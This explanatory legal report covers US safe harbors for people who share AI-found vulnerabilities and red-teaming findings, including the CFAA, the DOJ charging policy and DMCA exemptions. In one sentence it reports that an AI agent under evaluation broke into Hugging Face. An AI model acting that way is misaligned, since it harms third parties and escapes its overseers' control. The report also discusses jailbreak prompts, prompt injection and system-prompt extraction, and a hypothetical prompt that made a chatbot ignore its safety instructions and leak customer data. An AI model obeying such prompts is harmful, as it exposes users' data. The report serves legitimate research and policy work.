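# Legal safe harbors for sharing AI-discovered vulnerabilities and red-teaming findings

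## Who risks what when a security finding is shared

Security researchers look for weaknesses in software, hardware and online services so that someone can fix them before criminals use them. The work often involves the same acts as a break-in, such as getting past a password check, copying a program to take it apart, or sending a system input that its maker never intended. Under laws against hacking and copying, liability depends largely on those acts and only sometimes on the motive. A researcher who finds and reports a weakness can therefore face a lawsuit, a criminal charge or a closed account. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that shields people from a stated legal consequence if they meet stated conditions.

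AI has enlarged the problem in two ways. AI models now find security holes in bulk. By its own count, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects by November 2, 2026. The company knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. It had sent 3,225 without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. AI models also have faults of their own, and outsiders who probe them run legal risks that were not foreseen when older protections for security research were written.

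### Vulnerabilities, AI flaws and disclosure

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or a protocol that lets someone defeat its security, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker run code on a server. An AI flaw is any unwanted behavior of an AI system that is worth reporting, whether or not it affects security. A hiring model that penalizes women has an AI flaw but no vulnerability, while a chatbot that gives a user someone else's files has both.

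*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, also makes "flaw" the broadest term, but it extends "vulnerability" to any conditions that may lead to a harmful incident. The definition in the nonprofit evaluator Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is narrower: a security vulnerability must be clearly undesirable, open to harmful use in the near term, and fixable by a specific technical change. Most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) don't qualify, and neither do flattery, deception or bad mental-health advice. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these.

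The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output are not necessarily "security" work, so existing protections may not cover them.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a vulnerability first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay, which has commonly been 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the delay to 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic reasons that models can now help write the fix, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, and OpenAI usually waits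 for the vendor's consent before it publishes. A vendor still working on its patch at day 30 may well be angrier than one that had three months, so the shorter delay could raise the legal risk even though it lowers the security risk.

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In older security usage, the red team had the target's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for testing by outsiders who may not have permission. Permission matters because liability under anti-hacking law depends on authorization, which is permission to access a computer. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, though the exact definition varies by law and policy.

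### Four situations

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists eight areas of US law that can create legal risk for a researcher: anti-hacking law, copyright, the ban on circumventing digital locks, contract, defamation, trade secrets, wiretapping and export controls. Private parties can sue for money or for an order to stop, but only governments can bring criminal cases, the only kind that can lead to prison. Companies that share findings also face risks from antitrust law and regulatory enforcement.

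**An outsider tests a company's AI model.** Suppose a student checks whether a commercial chatbot will write malware and reports that it does. The AI provider is the party most likely to act against the student, for breach of contract, because terms of service often forbid the prompts the test needs. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) reviewed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere offered some protection for work beyond security research.

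A provider can sue a researcher, but closing the researcher's account is quicker and doesn't require a court. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so their account doesn't show how common suspensions were. Providers can also invoke anti-hacking and copyright law. OpenAI, for example, alleged that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT while preparing its lawsuit against the company. Researchers also risk prosecution when the output itself is illegal. If a test makes an image model produce child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that few reporting systems warn people of this.

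**When a researcher or lab uses AI to find a vulnerability in someone else's product,** the main legal threat comes from the product's owner. Anti-hacking law applies if the tester accessed the owner's live systems, copyright if the tester copied or altered the software, and contract if the license forbids reverse engineering. Anthropic limits its exposure by its choice of targets. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, whose licenses let anyone copy and run it, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization.

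An independent researcher also has to worry about the AI provider. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) cites draft guidance in which NIST, the US standards agency, concedes that providers cannot easily tell research from attack without more context. Filters and account bans therefore affect researchers as well as attackers. If criminals use the published details before customers have installed the fix, a customer who is harmed may also sue the researcher for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care).

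It is hard to establish how often owners sue. In Park and Albert's experience, most owners do not think suing is worth the money and bad publicity, and companies with mature security programs threaten legal action least often. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, estimated that researchers face threats of private suits much more often than threats of federal prosecution, but this was a judgment rather than a count.

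**A lab shares findings with the government or a rival.** Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have good reason to share findings because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and remedies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

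Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an enforcer or a private plaintiff might object if competitors discussing a flaw reached an understanding about prices or release dates. Reporting to the government carries a different risk, because the agency that receives the report, or another agency, may regulate the sender. Contracts can also restrict sharing. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested, and Anthropic later adapted the agreements so that key information could be shared more widely.

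**A lab reports that its own model caused harm.** In this case, the lab making the report is also the likely defendant. In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab in that position may face regulatory action, a negligence claim from the injured company, and criminal charges or a lawsuit under anti-hacking law. It may also be legally required to report the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of several state laws that make large developers report certain incidents. A candid report gives the injured party much of the evidence it needs, but staying silent can violate the reporting duty.

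### Protection for testing and protection for sharing

A law that protects security testing may not protect sharing the results. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) notes that the copyright exemption for good-faith security research does not cover distributing circumvention tools. A researcher who lawfully breaks a digital lock to study a device can therefore still face legal trouble for giving colleagues the program that broke it. Sharing findings also creates a risk of defamation claims, which testing alone does not, and export controls can apply when a researcher sends unpublished cryptographic information abroad.

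Reporting a vulnerability can help a company meet the requirements for suing the person who reported it. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, explains that a company usually needs $5,000 in losses to bring a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and that the cost of fixing the reported hole can count, even if the test itself damaged nothing. If the company had found the hole itself, it would have had no one to sue for the cost of the same repair.

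Permission to test for vulnerabilities and legal protection for sharing them can come separately. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields organizations that share certain security information, but it doesn't permit anyone to probe another company's computers. Company policies tend to allow testing but set conditions on disclosing the results. For instance, Anthropic asks participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays for reported vulnerabilities, not to tell third parties about a finding until the company confirms in writing that they may.

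### The forms a safe harbor takes

| Form | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Takes the conduct out of a legal prohibition | Every other law that covers the same conduct |
| Immunity from suit | Bars the claim, so that a court should dismiss it early | Claims and people outside the wording |
| Affirmative defense | Lets a defendant win by proving stated facts | The expense of getting that far |
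| Enforcement discretion | An authority chooses not to pursue conduct that the law would let it pursue | Other authorities, private suits, a change of policy |
| Contractual promise | A company undertakes not to sue, or not to close an account | Everyone who did not make the promise |
| Limit on use | Stops an authority or litigant from using reported information against the reporter | The same facts, learned from another source |

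These protections differ a good deal in strength. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors that they should not charge good-faith security research under the anti-hacking statute. That is enforcement discretion, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes the department's warning that nobody may rely on the policy as an enforceable right. The copyright exemption has firmer legal force, but its text also disclaims any effect on liability under other laws. Rapid7 proposed an affirmative defense to civil hacking claims based on financial loss, which would still have allowed suits over physical injury or threats to public safety. Even a researcher who won with such a defense might have paid a lawyer for a year.

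Promises from companies are the easiest to obtain and vary the most in wording. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise both a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. A researcher who has only the legal promise can still lose access to the model. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, released a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the framework extends to safety and "unexpected" AI behaviors.

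Pfefferkorn sides with the researchers but criticizes safe harbors. She argues that a statutory safe harbor tends to be either so complicated that honest people accidentally fall outside it or so loose that it protects malicious ones. She would instead bar lawsuits based on repair costs alone and make plaintiffs who cannot show enough other loss pay the defendant's legal fees. This would deter weak civil claims, but it would not stop companies from closing researchers' accounts or prosecutors from bringing criminal charges.

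### One finding, several adversaries

Suppose Dana, a freelance tester in Ohio, buys a home router and has a commercial AI model search its software for security flaws, and the model finds one. She sends a single request to the manufacturer's update server, which runs on a cloud company's machines, to check for the same flaw, and gets back a list of customers. She tells the manufacturer, waits 90 days, and publishes her account and a short program that demonstrates the attack. The manufacturer has promised on its website not to sue good-faith researchers, and it does not sue her.

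The cloud company made no such promise and can bring its own claim over the request to its machine. A federal prosecutor would probably not charge Dana, but states also prosecute computer crime, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind a prosecutor in Ohio. The AI provider may mistake her prompts for an attack and close her account. If her program defeats a digital lock, the copyright exemption does not cover giving the program away. If a criminal later uses the program to hijack a customer's router, the customer could sue her for negligence despite the manufacturer's promise, but might not win.

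How far any statute, policy or promise protects Dana depends on whom it covers and against whom, what conditions it sets, who judges whether she met them, and how long it lasts. It may cover the freelancer, her employer, or only a company that shares through an approved channel. When Klyman and colleagues looked at Meta's policy, the company kept the final decision on good faith for itself. The copyright exemption comes up for renewal every three years, and Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse and renewed it for short periods since September 2025.

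## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Justice Department's good-faith policy

Dana owned the router whose software she searched, but not the update server. Her one request to that server makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act relevant. The Act, which Congress passed in 1986, makes it a federal crime to access a computer without permission and lets private parties sue over the same conduct. It has no exemption for security research.

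### The offenses and the civil claim

The Act applies to any "protected computer", which is a broader category than the name suggests. In the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, it includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States. In practice that means anything connected to the internet, so every hosted AI model qualifies. Of the Act's seven groups of offenses, these matter most to testers:

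| Offense | What a prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and so obtained information | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage | The person knowingly sent a program, code or command and meant to cause damage without authorization | One year, or ten if a listed harm such as a $5,000 loss followed; more if someone was badly hurt or killed |
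| Reckless damage | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and recklessly caused damage | One year, or five if a listed harm followed |
| Damage and loss | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused both damage and loss, even by accident | One year |

An attempt carries the same penalties as a completed offense, so a tester whose attack fails can still face a charge. Obtaining information is a more serious offense when done for "private financial gain", and a prosecutor could argue that this covers a tester hoping for a bug bounty.

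"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Reading a file does no damage in this sense, but crashing a server does. A tester who crashes a server they had no permission to access may therefore commit the last offense in the table even if they were careful.

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue within two years if the violation involves one of five kinds of harm. The most common is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, so Pfefferkorn worries that a company can count its repair costs. The Supreme Court remarked in 2021 that the definition focuses on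 technological harms such as corrupted files. A researcher can cite that remark to argue that the cost of patching an existing vulnerability is not a loss, though lower courts have differed over how much weight the remark deserves. Customers cannot sue under the Act over negligently designed software, even though the company that made it can use the Act against a researcher who finds a flaw.

### What counts as permission

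The Act does not define "without authorization", but it defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a person exceeded authorized access by using a permitted system for a forbidden purpose. Under the broader reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime.

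In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academic researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution and sued the government. A federal district court in Washington concluded that violating a public website's terms is not a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers therefore had no prosecution to fear. The decision favored people who audit algorithms, but a district court's reading does not bind other courts, and a website could still have sued the researchers for breach of contract.

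The Supreme Court took up the wider question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to search a license-plate database for police work and ran a search in return for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for Congress, explains that the case depended on the word "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". The government took the phrase to mean entitled to obtain the information in those circumstances, which would have made Van Buren's motive decisive. The Court, by six votes to three, took it to mean entitled to obtain the information by using that computer. Under that reading, a person who is allowed to open a folder commits no offense by opening it for a bad reason, but may commit one by getting into a folder that is closed to them. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared the case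 to trespass, where permission to enter land for one purpose doesn't cover entering it for another.

The Court's reasoning in *Van Buren* helps people who test chatbots. A user who asks a commercial chatbot for malware, against its terms, has permission to use the system but is using it for a forbidden purpose, and under that reasoning this should not violate the Act. But the Court described permission as a gate that is either up or down, and in a footnote it declined to decide whether a contract can close the gate or only technology can. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. A rule that computers are for business only would not make the game a crime, but a rule that nobody may open the "games" folder might. Similarly, if a chatbot's terms forbid users to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer, *Van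 Buren* doesn't settle whether that is a limit on how people may use the chatbot or on what they may access, and a court could see it either way.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data analytics company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result, finding that "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in. That ruling was preliminary. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is also of limited use for AI testing, because most hosted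 models require an account.

The same court has since considered who accesses a website when someone uses an AI tool to visit it. On August 4, 2026, it lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI agent off Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that when a customer gives the agent a task, the customer accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, points out that this can help or hurt researchers. The maker of the tool doesn't take on the user's liability, so a researcher who lacks permission cannot blame the software. Amazon can still pursue contract and tort claims under the ruling.

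### The 2022 charging policy

The Justice Department's good-faith policy came out of long discussions between prosecutors and hackers. *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* summarizes a 2026 talk by Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Department's cybersecurity unit. His account starts in 2012 with the felony prosecution of Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk, and continues through months of weekly phone calls. Bailey maintains that the Department never wanted to prosecute good-faith research. If that is right, the policy mainly formalized existing practice. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* likewise found it unclear how much would change.

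The policy itself, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, is a chapter in the manual for federal prosecutors. It tells them to decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The definition, which the Department took from the Copyright Office, has three parts:

- The person accesses a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability.
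- The person works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- The person uses the results primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer.

The harm requirement concerns how the researcher designed the test, so someone who took sensible precautions but still crashed a fragile server could qualify. The word "solely" is stricter. A person who looks for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

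Other parts of the policy rule out some charges whether or not the defendant was doing research. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public, including one that offers free or paid registration "without human intervention". Most commercial chatbots fit that description. A program that admits only researchers vetted by staff might not, so a tester with special access could have less protection on this point than an ordinary subscriber. Under the policy, a person may also breach a contract without losing authorization, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, much as the *Sandvig* researchers had planned to do.

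This protection weakens once a system's owner clearly withdraws permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that the researcher receives and understands. The Department will treat any later access as unauthorized. This matters for AI testers because providers sometimes suspend their accounts. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension may face more legal risk than before, particularly if the notice said they could no longer use the service at all. An automated message citing "unusual activity" would be weaker evidence that the provider had withdrawn permission.

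The Department does not appear to have changed the policy since. The version on its website in May 2026 was still dated May 2022. In August 2026, another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) described good-faith research as still depending on the 1986 statute and the Department's discretion.

The Department also has not extended the policy to non-security AI research. In 2024 its computer-crime section supported a copyright exemption for research into harmful AI outputs, but the charging policy still refers only to a "security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who tests a lending model for racial bias can rely on the rule about terms of service, but if the test gets past a technical barrier, the good-faith provision does not cover it. Even for security work, Bailey considers it unsettled whether a jailbreak prompt counts as unauthorized access, since a chatbot is meant to take commands from users.

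The Department can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute a test that the policy covered when the researcher ran it. Prosecutors must consult the Department's computer-crime section before they file charges under the Act, which makes a case that violates the policy less likely. But private plaintiffs can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges. MIT's *Vulnerability Disclosure Research Law SLIC* warns researchers that many states have their own versions of the Act.

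### A chatbot that shows a stranger's data

Suppose Owen, a graduate student in California, pays for a chatbot that lets customers upload documents. He is testing whether he can get it to ignore its safety instructions when one prompt produces part of another customer's tax return. He is startled and tries the prompt again to check whether the model made the document up, and he gets a second customer's bank statement. He takes screenshots, stops, and reports the problem to the company that evening.

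Under the federal statute, Owen had permission to use the chatbot but probably not to see other customers' files, which resemble the prohibited Folder X. The offense requires intent, though, and he did not expect his first prompt to produce the tax return. The second prompt carries more legal risk because he knew by then what it might produce. His lawyer could argue that no barrier blocked him, since the system returned the file in response to an ordinary message. A prosecutor would reply that a barrier can show he was not allowed in even if it failed to keep him out, and the Department's policy takes that view. Owen did no "damage" because he altered nothing and the service kept running.

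The company could still sue him. If it hires an investigator at $400 an hour to find out what leaked, the bill passes $5,000 in the thirteenth hour. The company would have to show that Owen violated the Act and that the investigator's bill counts as loss.

Under the Department's policy, federal prosecutors would probably not charge Owen. But the policy specifically allows charges against a person who has permission to use only their own account on a shared service and gets into someone else's. His defense would be that he was looking for a security flaw, used one extra prompt to confirm it, and reported it at once. If he had gone on to collect 500 documents to show how bad the leak was, he would find it much harder to argue that he had designed the test to avoid harm. If he had been testing the chatbot for political bias when the tax return appeared, he would have trouble showing that he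 was "solely" looking for a security flaw, and would have to rely on his lack of intent.

California's computer-crime law is stricter. It punishes a person who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses data from it, and Owen's screenshots are copies. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that this can cover someone who logs in with a valid password and then misuses what they find, so *Van Buren* may not help him. An owner who sues under the California law doesn't need to show $5,000 in losses, and can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the access altered anything. A county prosecutor could also bring a case.

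Owen also had to decide whether to report what he saw. *Coders' Rights Project*, from the digital-rights group EFF, describes the dilemma of a researcher who may have broken the law by accident. Reporting the flaw reveals the violation, but keeping quiet leaves the flaw unfixed. If the leaked files had been medical or school records, Owen could have faced further trouble under privacy laws, as CERT/CC's *Avoid Risk* cautions. He would have been safer if he had stopped at the tax return, kept only enough to identify the leak, and let the company confirm it.

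### Evidence that legal risk deters researchers

Describing these risks is easier than showing that they deter research. Carrier Management (2022), reporting on the 2022 policy, called concerns about the Act "largely theoretical" but noted that critics could point to many cases of what they saw as misuse.

The best measurements of legal pressure on vulnerability researchers come from *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017). Four security researchers, two academic and two independent, asked 75 makers of consumer technology for permission to test one product from each. The requests went mostly to technical managers, and companies that did not answer got a letter addressed to their top lawyer. Only 30 companies responded. Most of the 75 either would not discuss permission or attached significant restrictions,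 and the academics got noticeably better responses than the independents. Three other researchers agreed to take part but then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies, some of which helped fund their work.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed more than 100 vulnerability researchers. Almost a quarter had faced legal threats or action over their research, and many considered legal risk a significant concern. But the threats could have been based on copyright or contract as well as the Act. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond, while those who had quit the field because of legal risk were unlikely to be asked. The survey is from 2017, before *Van Buren* and the charging policy.

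Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. In an interview study covered by Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, some researchers reported flaws through intermediaries, and some never published them. In Britain, which has its own hacking statute, 80 percent of cybersecurity professionals said they had worried about breaking the law at work, according to research cited in the April issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). Such worry changes what at least some researchers do, but no one knows how many flaws go unfound as a result or whether the 2022 policy made researchers any bolder.

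### The case for a statutory defense

Advocates want Congress to amend the Act to protect good-faith research. In June 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed this among the requests researchers could take to congressional staff that month. A statute would outlast a change of administration, and it could also protect researchers from private lawsuits, which the charging policy cannot do.

Advocates gained another argument on August 12, 2026, when President Trump issued a memorandum authorizing vetted private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with government approval for each operation. The August issue of *Policy Pulse* complains that the government has created a formal way to get permission for offensive hacking while defensive researchers still depend on prosecutors' discretion. The law firm Crowell & Moring read the memorandum as offering participating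 companies immunity from federal prosecution but no protection from civil suits.

Prosecutors object that criminals would claim the defense too. Suppose the police arrest an intruder who has copied a customer database but has not yet tried to sell it. The intruder has done roughly what a careless researcher might do, and could tell a jury that they were about to report to the company. The Department's warning about extortion that "might be called 'research'" reflects the same worry.

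How serious this problem is depends on how the law is drafted. If it exempted good-faith research, prosecutors might have to disprove good faith in every case. If Congress instead created an affirmative defense, it could make the defendant prove good faith, and could require the defendant to have taken little data and contacted the owner before getting caught. Most thieves would fail that test, but so would some honest researchers who were slow to write to the company. Pfefferkorn makes this complaint about safe harbors in general. Prosecutors already apply a good-faith definition when they decide whether to bring charges, but a statutory defense would let a judge or jury overrule them.

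The objection is much weaker against a defense limited to civil suits, like the one Rapid7 proposed. Prosecutors could still charge the intruder who has the database, and researchers would have a defense against lawsuits, which Rapid7 thinks they are threatened with far more often than prosecution. But a defense under this Act alone would not stop a company from suing under other laws. In July 2026, a federal judge relied on trade secret law to order the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

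## Copyright law and the request to exempt AI red teaming

Testers can also be sued under copyright law, even if they never touch anyone else's computer. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, largely to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and music. The act added Section 1201 to the copyright code, and that section forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software counts as such a work, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) lists it alongside books and movies.

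Circumventing includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, removing or disabling its lock, without the copyright owner's permission. Decrypting a router's software to look for flaws counts, even if the person owns the router and sells no copies. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the copyright owner must also show a link to actual copying. The Federal Circuit required a link in 2004, in a case about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes most of the big American AI labs, rejected that requirement in 2010.

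An owner who sues under Section 1201 does not have to show the $5,000 loss that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires, and can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention instead of proving damages. Willful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime.

Congress wrote permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research, but they are narrow. A tester loses the security testing exception if the test breaks any other law. A court must also consider whether the tester used the results only to protect the tested system's owner or shared them directly with the developer, which makes the exception harder to rely on for anyone who plans to publish.

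### The three-year rulemaking and the security exemption

Researchers rely more on temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt classes of works from the ban for the next three years, with advice from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of a class of works, or probably will. The 2024 rule, published on GovInfo, sets the standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

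The exemption for good-faith security research dates from 2015. It first covered only consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. The Office dropped the limits on device type in 2018, and in 2021 it dropped a condition that had taken the exemption away from anyone whose research broke another law. The present text contains the definition of good-faith research that the Justice Department borrowed for its charging policy, and it adds two conditions:

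- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or has permission from whoever owns or operates the computer.
- The researcher does not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

The first condition limits how useful the exemption is for AI testing. A person who runs a model on their own laptop meets it, but someone who tests a hosted chatbot is using the company's servers and would need the company's permission.

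The exemption has not ended legal threats. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) report that copyright holders have threatened one of them with litigation in the last three years over his research on voting-system software. They also report that software makers have threatened journalists for covering security research. The two professors had an interest in showing that the exemption is still needed, but their lawyer signed the petition under penalty of perjury.

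### The 2024 request

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters argued for a broader version that would cover "trustworthiness" research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that this included research into biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Office held a hearing in April 2024. That August its staff met the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on security research law, and two academics, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. The memorandum of that meeting, Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), requests protection "not limited to security or safety".

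Groups representing copyright owners opposed the request. The Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal violations of Section 1201, supported an exemption, as did NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that members of Congress also wrote to the Office in favor of legal protection.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, nevertheless recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed her advice. Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI matters, but she found that the harms the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than Section 1201. If an AI company closes a researcher's account for sending jailbreak prompts, it is enforcing its terms of service, and a copyright exemption would not require it to reopen the account. She suggested that Congress or another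 agency might be better placed to act. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) quotes the Office calling Section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies."

This reasoning seems sound for hosted models. It is weaker for models built into phones, cars or cameras, where no account is involved and encryption may be the only barrier to a researcher.

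### What the Office cleared and what stays exposed

The refusal came with a useful concession. At the Hacking Policy Council's request, the Office considered whether common ways of testing AI count as circumvention at all. The analysis takes up several pages of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's full recommendation. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarizes it, the Office does not think that any of these techniques, used alone, violates Section 1201:

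- injecting prompts or using jailbreak prompts
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time

The conclusion makes sense for jailbreaks because the user already has access to the model and the prompt only changes its output. A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 suit over jailbreak prompts can now cite the Office in reply. But courts don't have to agree with the Office, and its view concerns only Section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban can still be unauthorized access under the anti-hacking law.

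HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes the ruling as providing some clarity but not the full protection researchers had asked for. The clearest example of the remaining gap is a security camera that recognizes faces using an encrypted model stored on the device.

| Test | Is it circumvention? | Does the security exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending jailbreak prompts to a hosted chatbot | Not in the Office's view | It doesn't need to |
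| Decrypting the model on a camera the tester bought, to see if someone could hijack it | Yes | Yes, if the tester meets the other conditions |
| Decrypting the same model to see if it misidentifies Black people more often | Yes | Probably not |
| Breaking encryption on the camera maker's server without permission | Yes | No |

The second and third tests may involve the same commands on the same camera and differ only in purpose. A researcher could fairly call mistaking one face for another a security flaw if the camera unlocks a front door, but not if it counts shoppers by age and race. The word "solely" in the good-faith definition is also a problem for a researcher who wants to study both hijacking and bias. They could avoid this by testing for bias from the outside, holding photographs up to the lens, but they would learn less about why the model errs.

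### Sharing an AI-built testing tool

Section 1201 also forbids making or supplying tools and services for circumventing access controls. A tool falls under this ban if its primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2023) explains that the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from this ban, so the security exemption does not cover sharing tools.

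In a 2001 case that is still relevant, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted a program for unlocking DVDs and linked to other copies of it. The government has been more lenient toward scholarship. When the cryptographer Matthew Green challenged the law because he wanted to publish a book containing code that could bypass security measures, the government conceded that the ban would not apply to his book. That concession may not help someone who posts a ready-to-run program on GitHub, which is very different from an academic book.

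Whether an AI model wrote the tool should not matter, because the test concerns what the tool is for, and the person who publishes it is the one supplying it. A general-purpose model that can read machine code is unlikely to qualify as a circumvention tool because it has many other uses. A script the model writes to strip one manufacturer's encryption probably does qualify. A library of jailbreak prompts should be safe under this statute if the Office is right that jailbreaking is not circumvention.

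It is harder to classify an agent that accepts any device's software, works out and removes the encryption, and then hunts for bugs. Bug hunting may be its main purpose, but the ban extends to components, so a copyright owner could challenge the decryption module alone. The developer could publish the bug-hunting code and only describe the decryption method in prose. Keeping the decryption code private and decrypting devices for other people would not avoid the ban, because it covers services too.

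The permanent exceptions allow some sharing of tools. The encryption research exception lets a researcher give tools to a collaborator, and the security testing exception lets people distribute tools made solely for testing that meets its conditions. A lab that sends its script to a named colleague for a specific authorized test is in a better legal position than one that posts it publicly.

### Using AI on closed-source programs

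Much AI analysis of commercial software never triggers Section 1201. Companies often ship programs as unencrypted machine code, which a model can translate into a readable form without bypassing any access control. The license may still forbid this, but that would be a matter of contract law. Section 1201 becomes relevant when the maker has encrypted the program or locked the chip that stores it to prevent copying.

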